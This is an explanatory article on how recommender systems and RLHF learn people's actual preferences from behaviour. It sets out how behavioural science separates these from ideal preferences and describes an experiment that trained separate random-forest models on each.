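# Modelling actual and ideal preferences in machine learning

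## How machines learn what people want from what they do

A reader opens a news app, clicks on a story about a celebrity's paternity dispute, and wishes she had read about personal finance instead. Her actual preference for an article is how much she wants to read it now, temptation included, while her ideal preference is how much she would like to want to read it, by her own standards. Khambatta, Mariadassou and colleagues (2023), in *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off*, trained a separate recommendation model on each kind of preference. The contrast between gossip and finance in this example comes from their results.

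Machine learning is the branch of computer science in which programs derive rules from examples instead of following rules that a programmer wrote. Most programs that learn what people want learn it from behaviour, so they model actual preferences. Vast amounts of behaviour are recorded, but there is usually no record of a person's wish to want something else. Psychologists and economists described the gap between actual and ideal preferences long before news feeds existed, and there is now a smaller body of research on how models can learn ideal preferences as well.

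### Targets, labels and rankings

Kliegr, Bahník and Fürnkranz (2019), in *Advances in Machine Learning for the Behavioral Sciences*, explain the standard set-up with an invented survey of 14 people. Each row of a table lists one person's education, marital status and sex, and whether they have children. The last column records whether they approved of some policy. A learning algorithm searches the table for regularities and builds a model from them. In this example, the model is a tree of questions that starts with marital status and predicts approval for anyone who is married. The model can then predict approval or disapproval for people who never took the survey.

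The approval column holds the learning target, the quantity that engineers train a model to predict or, in other set-ups, to maximise. Each "yes" or "no" in the column is a training label, the recorded value of the target for one example. The algorithm works the same way whatever the column means, so if the survey had asked people whether they would like to be the sort of person who approves, it would have built a different model from the same four facts about them.

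A recommender is software that selects and orders items for a user. In the news app, each row of the table stands for one reader who saw one headline. The descriptive columns might hold the topic, the publisher and the reader's past clicks, and the label is whether she clicked this time. Clicks, viewing time and session length are together called engagement. Schnabel et al. (2020) call such signals implicit, because a system collects them passively, and contrast them with explicit signals such as ratings, which take the user some effort. In Stanford HAI's *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026), the researcher Ziv Epstein says that platforms use engagement as their main measure of interest because it is easy to measure.

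Many recommenders also use evidence from other people. *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (2022) describes how such systems combine upvotes and watch time across many users to rank items for a different user. A newcomer who resembles our reader may find gossip at the top of her feed before she has clicked on anything, because the system treats what tempted other people as evidence about her.

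The social network X offers an unusually open view of the whole process, since it has published much of its code. Li and Gao (2026), in *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?*, reconstruct the version of March 2023. For each request the system gathered about 1,500 candidate posts, roughly half of them from accounts that the user followed. A simple statistical model thinned out the pool. A neural network then estimated, for each remaining post, the probability that this user would reply to it, repost it, like it, watch its video or react against it. The last stage multiplied each probability by a weight and added up the results:

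S = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₖpₖ

Here p is the predicted probability of one kind of reaction, w is the weight of that reaction, and S is the score the system used to rank posts. A reply had a weight of 13.5, a repost 1.0 and a like 0.5. Suppose the network gave a gossip post a 2% chance of a reply from our reader, a 5% chance of a repost and a 20% chance of a like. On these reactions alone, the post scores 0.27 + 0.05 + 0.10 = 0.42. A finance post with chances of 1%, 2% and 6% for the same reactions scores 0.185, so it ranks lower.

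X has since replaced the prediction model and changed the weights. In August 2026, Kumari's *X opens algorithm to public that determines how posts are ranked, filtered* reported on a much larger release of code for X's default feed, "For You", including the parameters that weight the signals. According to Li and Gao, the weights published that month cut the value of a reply from 13.5 to 5.0, but the form of the sum did not change.

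Li and Gao distinguish estimating the probabilities from setting the weights. Estimating the probabilities is forecasting, which an engineer can check against what users later did. Setting the weights is a judgement by the platform about what each reaction is worth, and an engineer cannot use click logs to show that 13.5 was the right number. A platform can therefore forecast a reader's behaviour almost perfectly and still serve her badly, if that behaviour is a poor guide to what she would choose on reflection.

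Rankers of this kind also use signs of disapproval. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm* points out that the 2023 formula put a high weight on predicted negative feedback, such as a tap on "not interested in this tweet". Our reader could use that button to get gossip out of her feed. But she would have to press it just when a headline attracts her, and if she could reliably resist the headline like that, she would need the button less.

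### Learning from comparisons of answers

Chatbots learn from a different kind of record. A language model trained only to continue text often rambles when someone asks it a question, and nobody can write down a formula for a good answer. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) instead has people compare answers. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes the basic method in three steps.

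Engineers first train a language model that can respond to a user's question. They then collect human judgements about which of several answers is best, and train a second model, the reward model, to predict those judgements. Finally, the language model generates answers, the reward model scores them, and the engineers adjust the language model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* (Lambert, Gilbert and Zick, 2023) describes the core of the process as a model of human preferences that acts as a reward function.

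The usual reward model rests on the Bradley–Terry formula, an old statistical model of paired contests. It gives each answer a number r and sets the probability that a person picks answer A over answer B at

P(A over B) = exp(r_A) / (exp(r_A) + exp(r_B))

An answer whose reward is one point higher than another's should be picked over it about 73% of the time. The reward model learns to predict picks, using the recorded picks as labels, and training adjusts the rewards until the predictions fit those labels as closely as possible. The language model is then trained to maximise the predicted reward.

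Lambert illustrates differences of style with two replies to someone who is panicking about a presentation the next day. One bluntly advises practice and sleep, while the other opens with sympathy and suggests a single run-through. A person who compares them tells the developer which reply she likes better as she reads it, but not whether she would stand by that choice a week later. Lambert calls the reward signal "at best a proxy objective" and warns that training can over-optimize it. RLHF is the part that deals with preferences in the training that now follows a model's initial training on text. Developers combine it with imitation of example answers and with reinforcement learning on problems, such as those in mathematics, where a program can check the result.

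### The revealed-preference assumption

Economists call a preference revealed when they infer it from a person's choices, and stated when they learn it by asking. Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022) note in *Recognising the importance of preference change* that commercial recommenders rely on past behaviour, and therefore on revealed preferences.

"Revealed" and "stated" describe how someone gathered evidence about a preference, and either kind of evidence can be about an actual or an ideal preference. If our reader honestly answers a survey question about how much she wants to read the gossip story right now, she is stating an actual preference. If she pays for a program that blocks gossip sites, her behaviour is evidence of her ideal preference. The comparisons in RLHF are answers to a question, but they may record only what people like in the moment.

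To get from behaviour to wants, a system needs an assumption that joins them. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, find it in its standard form in rational choice theory, and it comes to two premises:

1. Each person has one utility function, a rule that assigns a single number to every outcome according to how much the person prefers it.
2. Each choice maximises that function, or its expected value where outcomes are uncertain.

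Zhi-Xuan and colleagues find similar assumptions in RLHF and in recommender research, where many papers assume that the item a user is most likely to engage with is the one she finds most rewarding.

Suppose the app shows our reader ten pairs of headlines, each with one on gossip and one on finance, and she clicks on the gossip eight times. By the second premise, each click on gossip shows that gossip had the higher utility for her at that moment. By the first, no other number could represent her regret. The system estimates a click probability of 0.8 for gossip and 0.2 for finance, and fills the next feed of twenty headlines with gossip. If her habits hold, her engagement rises from ten clicks to sixteen. Every new click adds a label in favour of gossip, while the finance articles generate no labels because they no longer appear.

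Engineers' models allow for error in people's choices. The most common version, which Zhi-Xuan and colleagues call Boltzmann rationality, makes the probability of a choice c proportional to exp(β·E[U(c)]), where E[U(c)] is the expected utility of the choice and β measures how reliably the person picks the better option. At β = 0 choices are random, and as β grows they approach perfect maximisation. The reader's eight clicks out of ten on gossip give odds of four to one, which imply that β times the gap in expected utility equals the natural logarithm of 4, about 1.39. A lower β makes the estimated gap wider and a higher β makes it narrower, but for every positive β the model assigns gossip the higher utility. Random errors average out as data accumulate, but temptation biases choices in the same direction each time, so a thousand more clicks would only increase the system's confidence in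 the wrong estimate.

The usual tests would not catch this either. Researchers commonly grade recommenders by click-through rate, or by how many of the top-ranked items the user went on to choose. *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior* (2026) observes that these measures treat behaviour as the ground truth for satisfaction. Franklin and colleagues write that the industry has largely dropped systems that include users' ratings, because they predicted behaviour less well. That is a sound reason if the aim is to predict behaviour, but the ratings may still have held better information about what people would rather have been reading.

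Repeated rounds of learning make it even harder to infer what people want. *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* (2022) raises the problem that better predictions after many rounds have three possible explanations that are hard to tell apart: the system may have learned more about its users, their tastes may have shifted on their own, or its recommendations may have trained them into habits that raise its score.

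In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) argue that even a platform that cared only about its users' happiness, and not about profiting from clicks, would have trouble learning what they want from what they do. They imagine a party guest who empties a bowl of potato chips. A kind host who takes the empty bowl as proof of enjoyment will refill it, but the guest may be hoping that the host moves it out of reach. If the bowl had held salad, the guest might have welcomed a refill. The host sees the same empty bowl in both cases and, even with good intentions, can't tell from it whether the guest wants more.

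The two premises also suggest two repairs. A researcher who gives up the first can assume that the reader has two rankings of the same articles, and try to learn both. A researcher who gives up only the second can keep a single ranking, assume that the reader's clicks depart from it in some regular way, and try to correct for the departure. The choice is partly philosophical, and recommender researchers have mostly not made it. In *Like It or Not*, Khosrowi and Beck (2026) argue that the field has no coherent account of how preference, choice and welfare relate, and that it relies on economic theories that behavioural science and philosophy have since contradicted.

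### What a second target requires

A system that learns the reader's ideal preference as well as her actual one needs a label for the ideal preference, a model that predicts it, and a rule for acting when the two predictions differ.

The label is the hardest to come by, because the reader's ideal leaves no trace in an ordinary click log. Researchers have several places to look:

- They can ask her directly how much she would ideally want to read each article.
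- They can assume a particular bias, such as a pull towards immediate reward, and work back from her clicks to the preference that the bias distorted.
- They can check whether she returns to the app days later, when the pull of any one headline has faded.
- They can ask her, or someone judging on her behalf, whether an item serves her long-term goals.
- They can survey her personal values and score each post against them, an approach that Epstein's team has built into a browser extension for re-ranking feeds.

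Each source of evidence about preferences has its own errors. *Human bias in algorithm design* (2023) favours adding self-reports, along with signals such as search queries and interaction speed, to what algorithms predict. It rejects relying on stated preferences alone, since people often cannot explain why they prefer what they do. According to *User Simulation for Evaluating Information Access Systems* (2023), even a plain rating varies with the wording of the question, the rater's mood and the time since she read the item.

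The model has to predict the new label for articles the reader has not yet seen, using information the app has when it builds the feed. People will not answer a questionnaire about every headline, so a workable system collects ideal-preference labels from some people on some items and generalises to the rest, as a click model does. It also has to capture something the click model misses, because the second target would not change the feed if its predictions matched the click predictions.

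If the models of actual and ideal preferences rank the same article first, the feed can show that article first. If they disagree, the feed needs a rule for combining their predictions, and the simplest is a weighted average. Suppose that, on a scale from 0 to 100, the models predict an actual preference of 80 and an ideal preference of 20 for a gossip story, and 50 and 75 for an article on pensions. With a weight of α on the ideal preference and 1 − α on the actual one, the gossip story scores 80 − 60α and the pensions article scores 50 + 25α, so the pensions article ranks higher once α exceeds about 0.35. At α = 0.4, the scores are 56 and 60. A more lurid story, with an actual preference of 95 and the same ideal preference of 20, would then score 65 and rank first.

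In a weighted average, a strong enough actual preference can always make up for a low ideal preference. Li and Gao propose a different kind of rule for X, a gate that scales down a post's whole score when its predicted replies and quotations fall below a threshold, however many likes the system expects. A news feed could apply the same rule to the predicted ideal preference and hold back any story that scores under, say, 40. This would stop the lurid story, but someone must set the threshold, and neither the clicks nor the ratings determine what it or α should be. Khambatta and colleagues suggest giving part of that decision to users, who could ask for more articles on retirement savings and less celebrity gossip, even when they click more on the gossip.

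## How behavioural science tells actual from ideal preferences

To label our reader's ideal preference, an engineer has to know what to ask her or what to look for. Psychologists, economists and philosophers have proposed several methods. Some compare two feelings that a person has at the same moment, some compare her plan with what she does when the day comes, and some compare her choice with how much she enjoys the result. These methods give mostly the same results for gossip and personal finance, but in less clear cases they differ, so the labels depend on which method the engineer uses.

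### Wanting to want something else

The closest match to the contrast between actual and ideal preferences comes from social psychology. An attitude is a person's evaluation of something as good or bad. In *Wanting other attitudes*, DeMarree, Wheeler and colleagues (2014) distinguish a person's actual attitude from their desired attitude, the one they would like to have. An attitude concerns a single object, while a preference compares at least two, so a researcher studying preferences has to collect attitudes to several objects and rank them.

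In one of the studies by DeMarree and colleagues, 105 students at Ohio State University rated their attitudes to ten subjects, including exercise, abortion, Walmart and themselves. On scales from −4 to +4, they marked the attitude they actually had, the one they would ideally like to have and the one they felt they ought to have. The researchers averaged the ideal and ought answers to get the desired attitude. It differed from the actual attitude in about 53% of cases, ranging from 39% for exercise to 67% for the self, and the average gap was about one point.

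The frequency of such gaps depends on the sample and the question. In two other studies, the researchers first asked people whether they would like a different attitude to exercise, then how different. Half of 133 Stanford students said yes, but only 29% of a later sample of Stanford students and staff did. DeMarree and colleagues also acknowledge that asking separate questions may have led some participants to think they should give different answers. Still, the gaps were more than noise, since people with larger gaps felt more torn about the subject, even after the researchers controlled for mixed feelings about its good and bad sides. Their attitudes to exercise also predicted less accurately how many days they intended to exercise that week.

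Many of these gaps have nothing to do with temptation. About half of the Ohio students wished they had a different attitude to African Americans, and nearly all of those wanted a more positive one. These students disapproved of a feeling they had, rather than being torn between an immediate pleasure and a later benefit.

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt described the structure of such wishes in *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971). A first-order desire is a desire to do something, such as read the gossip story. A second-order desire is a desire to have, or to be rid of, a first-order desire. Frankfurt called a second-order desire a second-order volition when someone wants a particular desire to be the one that moves her to act. He illustrated the difference with a therapist who treats drug addicts and wants to feel their craving in order to understand them, but does not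 want to take the drug.

The therapist example shows that survey questions need to distinguish wanting to have a desire from wanting to act on it. A journalist who covers the tabloids might wish she shared her readers' taste for gossip and still hope to spend her evenings on something else. If a survey asked how much she would like to want gossip, she could honestly give a high number, but it would be a mistake for an app to fill her feed with gossip on that basis. It would be better to ask which of her desires she wants to act on.

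Second-order preferences are also more specific than values. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) places them in a layer of long-running commitments and identity, separate from both momentary wants and abstract values such as security and benevolence. For example, our reader may value security highly without wishing she were more interested in articles about pensions.

Higgins (1987), in *Self-Discrepancy*, distinguished two standards that people measure themselves against. The ideal self is the set of attributes a person hopes to have, and the ought self is the set she has a duty to have. Either standard can be her own or one she attributes to someone else, such as a parent. Higgins linked falling short of the ideal self with disappointment and sadness, and falling short of the ought self with guilt and anxiety.

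The Ohio students' ideal and ought answers were strongly correlated (0.81 on average), but on abortion the average ideal was slightly favourable and the average ought slightly unfavourable. When DeMarree and colleagues asked 107 Stanford students simply which attitude to capital punishment they desired, the answers depended on both the ideal and the ought, with weights of 0.63 and 0.28 respectively. Asking people what they would like to want therefore probably measures some sense of duty as well as aspiration.

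### Planners, doers and the pull of the present

Other researchers start from the options and when each brings its benefits. *Studies of Intrapersonal Conflict and its Implications* (Milkman, 2009) describes want/should conflict as what people feel when deciding between what they want to do and what they should do. The idea goes back to *Negotiating with Yourself and Losing* (Bazerman, Tenbrunsel and Wade-Benzoni, 1998), which distinguishes an impulsive "want" self from a deliberate "should" self. *Highbrow Films Gather Dust* (Milkman, Rogers and Bazerman, 2009) defines a want good as one that provides mainly short-term value, and a should good as one that provides mainly long-term benefits. *Harnessing Our Inner Angels and Demons* (Milkman, Rogers and Bazerman, 2008) reviews the circumstances that make people more likely to choose one or the other.

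"Should" here differs from "ought" in Higgins because a should good serves the person's own long-term interest, and she need feel no duty towards it. A stranger can also rate a film as a should good, but only the viewer can report her desired attitude to it.

Thaler and Shefrin (1981), in *An Economic Theory of Self-Control*, modelled the conflict as a problem of management. They described a person as one far-sighted planner, who cares about satisfaction over a whole lifetime, and a series of doers, each of whom lives for a single period and cares only about that period. The planner can't simply give orders, so she changes the doers' incentives or restricts their options, for example by putting money where they can't easily spend it. (Recommender researchers have since built formal models of users with two such parts.)

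Commitment, meaning the steps people take to bind their future selves, is important in this theory. Milkman and colleagues cite a field experiment by Ashraf, Karlan and Yin (2006), who offered former clients of a Philippine bank a savings account that would bind them in this way. Among the women, those whose answers to hypothetical questions had shown more impatience for immediate rewards were more likely to open the account. Their purchases and withdrawals alone would not have shown that they wanted to be held to a plan.

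A plan can also fail without two selves that want different things. In *Golden Eggs and Hyperbolic Discounting* (1997), Laibson modelled present bias, the extra weight that people put on immediate rewards, with one set of tastes and an unusual way of discounting. The value of an option today is

U = u₀ + b(d·u₁ + d²·u₂ + d³·u₃ + …)

Here u₀ is the reward today and u₁, u₂ and so on are the rewards on later days. The factor d is an ordinary discount for each day of waiting. The factor b, between 0 and 1, is a further discount on everything that does not happen today. (Economists usually write b as β, which has a different meaning in the Boltzmann formula.)

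Suppose b is one half and d is 1, so all later rewards count half as much as immediate ones. Film A is a thriller that gives a viewer 8 units of satisfaction on the day she watches it. Film B is a documentary that gives her 3 that day and 8 the next, when she thinks it over and talks about it.

| When she chooses | Value of film A | Value of film B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| A week ahead | 8 ÷ 2 = 4 | (3 + 8) ÷ 2 = 5.5 | B |
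| Tonight | 8 | 3 + 8 ÷ 2 = 7 | A |

A week ahead, all the rewards lie in the future, so the viewer halves them all and still prefers B. On the night itself, she halves only the reward B gives on the second day, so she switches to A, even though she has learned nothing new about either film and her tastes haven't changed. With these rewards, she will switch whenever b is below 0.625.

The reversal depends on the special treatment of today, not on impatience alone. If b were 1 and d were one half, the viewer would be very impatient and would choose A tonight, by 8 to 7. If she chose a week ahead, seven days of discounting would shrink both totals by the same factor, so she would still choose A. Economists who call the reversal a mistake usually take the plan made in advance as the standard, but that is a normative assumption about which behaviour counts as error. Laibson's formula fits the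 viewer's choices equally well whether or not she regrets the thriller.

Gul and Pesendorfer (2001), in *Temptation and Self-Control*, made temptation an attribute of the options themselves, and they looked for it in choices between menus. Each option has a value u, which is what it is worth to the person when it is the only thing available, and a temptation v. From a menu she picks the option with the highest u + v, and the menu as a whole is worth

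U(menu) = highest (u + v) − highest v

Suppose a finance article has a value of 6 and no temptation, and a gossip story has a value of 2 and a temptation of 3. Our reader picks finance because its value and temptation add up to 6, while those of the gossip add up to 5. A menu with finance alone is worth 6 to her, but the menu with both articles is worth only 6 − 3 = 3, because resisting the gossip involves 3 units of effort or annoyance. If the temptation rose to 5, the gossip's total would be 7 and she would give in. The menu would then be worth 7 − 5 = 2, the same as gossip alone.

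In the first case, a click log would show only that the reader chose the finance article. Her discomfort would show only if she could choose which articles she was offered, for instance with a switch that hides celebrity news. A person whose only problem is present bias, and who foresees it, might use the same switch to protect her plans. But she would have no reason to use it if she were sure to pick the finance article anyway, whereas the reader in Gul and Pesendorfer's model would still want the gossip hidden.

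### Films for tonight and films for later

*Mixing virtue and vice* (Read, Loewenstein and Kalyanaraman, 1999) used real films to test whether people choose differently for now and for later. Volunteers chose from 24 videos, some highbrow and some lowbrow, such as *Groundhog Day*. Some chose all their films at once, so they would see most of them only after a delay, and others chose one at a time. Those who chose all at once picked more highbrow films. In *four weddings and discount rate* (2009), a blogger gives a second-hand recollection of a film experiment of this type, which offers a rough idea of how large such a shift can be. About 60% of people took the lowbrow film for the same night, and the proportions were roughly reversed for a week ahead.

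Delay was probably not the only cause. Read and Loewenstein (1995), in *Diversification Bias*, had shown that people choose more variety when they pick several things together than when they pick each one just before using it. Someone who picks several films at once may therefore include a serious one for variety rather than self-improvement. Read and colleagues expected this effect, and people who chose all their films at once did make more mixed selections. The researchers found both the delay and variety effects again when people chose between instant-win lottery tickets and tickets for a later prize draw. A wish to seem cultured can hardly explain a taste for prize draws, so the second experiment strengthens the case for delay. It does not settle which choices were better, and the researchers ended by asking which way of choosing comes closer to what people "really" want.

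Milkman and colleagues looked for the same reversal outside the laboratory, in the records of Quickflix, an Australian company that rented DVDs by post. Customers kept an ordered list of films they wanted, held up to three at a time and paid no late fees. They chose films to watch later when they made the list, and a film to watch now when they picked from the discs they had at home. The data covered 4,474 customers and 101,545 rentals between March and June 2006.

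The researchers placed each film on a scale from want to should using ratings from 145 American volunteers, who scored films separately on each quality. They subtracted the want score from the should score for 500 films that Quickflix stocked, then used genre, age and other features to estimate this difference for the whole catalogue of 17,258 films. The most extreme should film was a wartime documentary, *Kokoda Frontline*.

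The researchers then picked out 11,964 pairs of films that a customer had rented one after the other and held at the same time. Customers returned the pair in reverse order 13.3% of the time when the first film was more of a should than the second, and 11.3% of the time when it was more of a want. Adjusting for the customer and the length of the films reduced the difference to 1.3 percentage points, compared with an average reversal rate of 12%. Customers also kept should films longer. The model predicted that the same customer would hold *Kokoda Frontline* about a day and a half longer than *Alien vs. Predator*.

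These effects are small, although they may understate the real ones, because some customers must have watched the first film before the second arrived. A more serious problem for a system that has to learn about individuals is that the signal was faint in any one person's records. When the researchers analysed 3,915 customers separately, 55% tended to keep should films longer, and the rest showed no such tendency or the opposite one. The scores also came from strangers on another continent and measured what people in general consider improving. *Kokoda Frontline* would have counted as a should film even for a Quickflix customer who had no wish to know about the war in New Guinea.

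The customers may also have had good reasons to hold should films longer. They may have liked these films more and watched them twice, although the most should-like films were less popular. Or they may have been saving a serious film for the rare evening when they would be in the mood for it. Milkman and colleagues found that customers held should films for less extra time as they rented more, and they argue that experience would not weaken a sensible habit. This is evidence against the mood explanation but doesn't rule it out, since experience could also teach people how often the mood comes. In a separate survey of 121 people who had returned such a pair out of order, 64.5% said the want film was more appealing at the time, and 31.4% said they were saving the should film for the right mood.

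### Choosing, enjoying and craving

A return date does not show whether the customer enjoyed the film. Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin (1997), in *Back to Bentham?*, separated two meanings of utility. Decision utility is the weight an outcome carries in a choice, and it is the kind that revealed preferences reflect. Experienced utility is how good or bad the outcome feels as it happens, added up over its duration. In the film example, the decision utilities on the night are 8 for the thriller and 7 for the documentary. If the rewards measure enjoyment, the experienced utilities are 8 for the thriller and 11 for the documentary.

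In that example, the film with more experienced utility is also the one the viewer had planned to watch, but enjoyment and ideals can conflict. Someone may watch a harrowing film about a war because she thinks she ought to know what happened. She may get no pleasure from it, that day or later, and still be satisfied that she chose well. A system that maximised her enjoyment would not have shown her the film.

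The neuroscientists Kent Berridge and Terry Robinson also distinguished wanting from liking. Wanting, in their sense, is the pull of a reward or a reminder of it, and liking is the pleasure of having it. In *What is the role of dopamine in reward* (1998), they reported on rats that had lost nearly all the dopamine in the brain regions studied. The rats no longer ate voluntarily, but their facial reactions to a sweet taste were normal. According to Berridge and Robinson's theory of addiction, repeated drug use can increase wanting while liking stays the same or fades.

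Recommender researchers use the term "actual preference" in a way that can include both wanting and liking. A reader may open a gossip story because she will enjoy it, or she may click because of the headline and close the page two minutes later, feeling nothing much. Her ideal preference might be low in both cases. But she would miss the story she enjoys if it disappeared, so a designer has much more reason to keep it than the other one.

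### Three hard cases

Frankfurt imagined three addicts whose cravings are equally strong. The unwilling addict hates his addiction. He wants both to take the drug and to refrain, but he wants to act on the desire to refrain. The willing addict is content with his addiction and would renew his craving if it faded. Frankfurt called the third a wanton because he doesn't care which of his desires he acts on. All three take the drug, so the records of their behaviour could be identical.

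The definition of ideal preference separates the unwilling addict, who has a high actual preference for the drug and a low ideal one, from the willing addict, whose preferences are both high. It does not clearly apply to the wanton, who would have to make up an answer if a questionnaire required a number. A test for present bias can miss the unwilling addict's conflict, because his choices never reverse if his craving is so constant that he would order next week's supply today. He does not need better information either, since people often knowingly act against their own interest, as Loewenstein (1996) observes in *Out of Control*. An offer to put the drug out of his reach would reveal more, at least if he were calm enough to accept it.

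The next case is a student whose parents want her to become a doctor. She dislikes reading about medicine and doesn't want to like it, but feels she ought to. On the scale from −4 to +4, she rates her actual attitude at −3, her ideal at −3 and her ought at +3. Averaging the ideal and the ought gives a desired attitude of 0, which is 3 points from her actual attitude. An app trained on that average would send her anatomy articles that she neither likes nor wants to like. DeMarree and colleagues themselves advise against averaging when the two standards conflict. Treating the ideal and the ought separately, as Higgins would, solves this version of the problem.

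In a harder version, the student has adopted her parents' hopes and sincerely reports an ideal of +3. There is evidence that other people can influence such reports. DeMarree and colleagues asked 90 Americans for their views on a tax on junk food. They then told some participants that people with a different view tended to be independent thinkers who managed their lives well, and told others the same about people who shared their view. The gap between actual and desired attitudes averaged 1.61 points in the first group and 0.59 in the second. A few sentences from a stranger had this effect, so years of parental influence could presumably have a larger one.

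An ideal can still be the student's own if other people influenced it, since most people got their standards from somebody. It matters more whether she would still accept the ideal if she saw clearly how she came by it. Franklin and colleagues call her view on that a preference-change preference, meaning a preference about how one's preferences form. None of the paired ratings in these studies would record it.

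In the last case, the choice made in the moment seems to reflect the person's ideal preference better than her earlier plan does. On Monday a woman plans to spend all of Saturday on a report. By noon on Saturday she is exhausted, so she stops and watches a film, and on Sunday she is glad she did. As in the present-bias example, she gives up a plan with later benefits for an immediate pleasure. An economist who fitted Laibson's formula to her behaviour would find a b below 1, and a researcher who sorted options into wants and shoulds would count the film as a lapse.

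Both would be trusting Monday's plan too much, because on Saturday the woman knew how tired she was, and on Monday she had not. Vosgerau, Scopelliti and Huh (2019) relay Loewenstein's argument that far-sighted behaviour, such as workaholism or excessive frugality, can also be a failure of self-control. A workaholic may have to make an effort to rest. Asking the woman for her ideal might not help either, because she would have rated how much she would like to want to rest low on Monday and higher on Sunday, and "by her own standards" does not determine which day's standards count. Franklin and colleagues add that some people feel their true preferences emerge in the more emotional parts of their lives, which bears on the separate dispute over whether the reflective self has special authority.

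To tell the tired woman from a procrastinator, a researcher would need her judgement after the event as well as the plan and the choice. The other distinctions need different records:

| Distinction | What it contrasts | Data that would measure it |
|---|---|---|
| Actual and desired attitudes | The attitude a person has and the one she would like to have | Two ratings of the same item by the same person |
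| Ideal and ought selves | What she hopes to be and what she feels obliged to be | Separate ratings for hope and duty, with a note of whose standard each one is |
| Second-order desires | A desire and her wish to have it or act on it | Answers about which of two conflicting desires she wants to act on |
| Want/should conflict | Short-term value and long-term benefit | Her own ratings of each item on both, together with her choices |
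| Planner and doer | Concern for a lifetime and concern for the present period | Her use of blockers, locked savings and other commitments, and her attempts to undo them |
| Present bias | A choice for later and a choice for now | Repeated choices between the same items, ahead of time and on the day, with no new information in between |
| Temptation | The value of an option and its pull | Choices between menus, including whether she removes an option that she would have resisted |
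| Decision and experienced utility | The weight of an outcome in a choice and how it feels | Choices, plus ratings of enjoyment during and after the experience |
| Wanting and liking | The pull of a reward and the pleasure of having it | Craving or effort beforehand, and pleasure once she has it |

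## Training one model on each preference: the news recommendation experiment

Khambatta and colleagues had people rate the same item twice, once for their actual preference and once for their ideal preference, which is the simplest way to get labels for both. One of the four researchers, Christian Wheeler, had earlier worked with DeMarree on desired attitudes. The team wanted to know whether a program could predict which article a stranger would ideally want to read, and whether she would be better off with that article than with the one she actually wanted.

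*Scientific Reports* published the results in June 2023. The researchers used the price of Apple News Plus at the time of the study as a benchmark. Apple launched that subscription in 2019, so the trial took place between 2019 and 2023.

### Two labels for every article

The team recruited 1,000 people for a training study and kept the 898 who passed its attention checks. Each participant saw 52 posts of news articles from a large social media platform and, for each post, answered "How much do you ACTUALLY want to read this article?" and "How much would you IDEALLY want to read this article?" on a 100-point scale. The team used these answers as training labels, which assumes, perhaps wrongly, that people can report their ideals.

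Participants also set two sliders for every post, showing how likely they were to read the article straight away and to put it on a reading list for later. The researchers told them to assume that every article took about two minutes to read. Ten of the 52 articles formed the pool for later recommendations. The models' inputs were each person's 84 "read now" and "save for later" scores on the other 42 articles.

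A newcomer can give the same 84 answers without rating anything by her ideals, so labels from 898 people are enough to make predictions for everyone else. The reading list question also resembles the Quickflix queue, since both record what someone would choose for later. A reader who would save an article on pensions but not open it now hints at a gap between her two preferences. But both scores only record what people said they would do. The researchers call them interactions with the posts, though nobody in the training study clicked on a headline or added anything to a real reading list.

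### Two forests for each article

For each of the ten articles in the pool, Khambatta and colleagues trained one model to predict the actual rating and another to predict the ideal rating, twenty models in all. The two models for each article used the same inputs and algorithm and differed only in their labels.

The algorithm was a random forest, which combines many decision trees like the one that predicted approval of a policy in Kliegr's invented survey. To grow a tree for the ideal rating of a finance article, the standard version draws a random sample of the training participants, in which some people appear more than once and others not at all. It then splits the sample by the question that best separates people with high ideal ratings from people with low ones, such as whether their "save for later" score for a post on mortgages was above 60. For each split, it considers only a random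 selection of the 84 inputs. It keeps splitting the groups until they are small, and the tree's prediction for a newcomer is the average ideal rating of the group that matches her answers.

A single tree is unreliable because a few unusual people can change its questions. The forest contains many trees, each grown from a different random sample, and averages their predictions. If three trees predicted 70, 55 and 64 for our reader, the forest would predict 63. Since the trees make partly different mistakes, averaging removes some of the error. Khambatta and colleagues chose the method because it can find complicated relationships that nobody specified in advance. For example, a high "read now" score for a celebrity post might go with a low ideal rating for gossip, but only among people who also saved several serious articles.

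Training a separate pair of models for each article suits an experiment better than a news app. The forests could predict the preferences of new people, but only for ten articles that 898 others had already rated. To recommend an eleventh article, the researchers would have to collect ratings for it and train two more forests, and by then the news might be old. A news app would need models that use features of the article, such as its topic and wording. This experiment did not test how well such models would predict ideal ratings.

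### How accurate the predictions were

To test the models on people they had not been trained on, the researchers randomly split the 898 participants into ten groups. They trained the models on nine groups, predicted the ratings of the tenth, and repeated this until they had predictions for every participant.

The predictions missed a person's own rating by about 25 points on average. The root mean square error, which squares each miss before averaging and so gives more weight to large misses, was 29.9 points for actual preferences and 29.5 for ideal ones. (Two misses of 10 and 40 points have a plain average of 25 and a root mean square of about 29.)

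An error of 30 points on a 100-point scale is large. Predicting the average rating for everyone would give a root mean square error equal to the standard deviation of the ratings. This was about 34 points for the article with the highest average actual rating and about 33 for the one with the highest average ideal rating. If ratings of the other articles varied by a similar amount, the forests reduced the error by only about 4 points.

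A recommender can tolerate errors in its predicted ratings if it still puts the right article near the top. The article with the highest predicted rating was among the participant's top three at least 55% of the time, compared with about 30% for an article picked at random from ten.

The researchers also compared the forests with a system that gives everyone the article with the highest average rating. Participants gave an average actual rating of 59.1 to the article that the forests picked for them and 52.5 to the one picked for everyone. On the ideal scale, the averages were 68.3 and 65.1. Khambatta and colleagues describe their system as a way to serve each person's unique ideals, but personalisation added only 3.2 points to ideal ratings, compared with 6.6 to actual ratings.

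The last check was whether the two sets of models picked articles that differed in the intended way. They chose different articles for 448 of the 898 participants, who had rated those articles as follows:

| Article | Average actual rating | Average ideal rating |
|---|---|---|
| Picked by the actual-preference models | 56.5 | 50.3 |
| Picked by the ideal-preference models | 52.1 | 65.1 |
| Difference | −4.4 | +14.8 |

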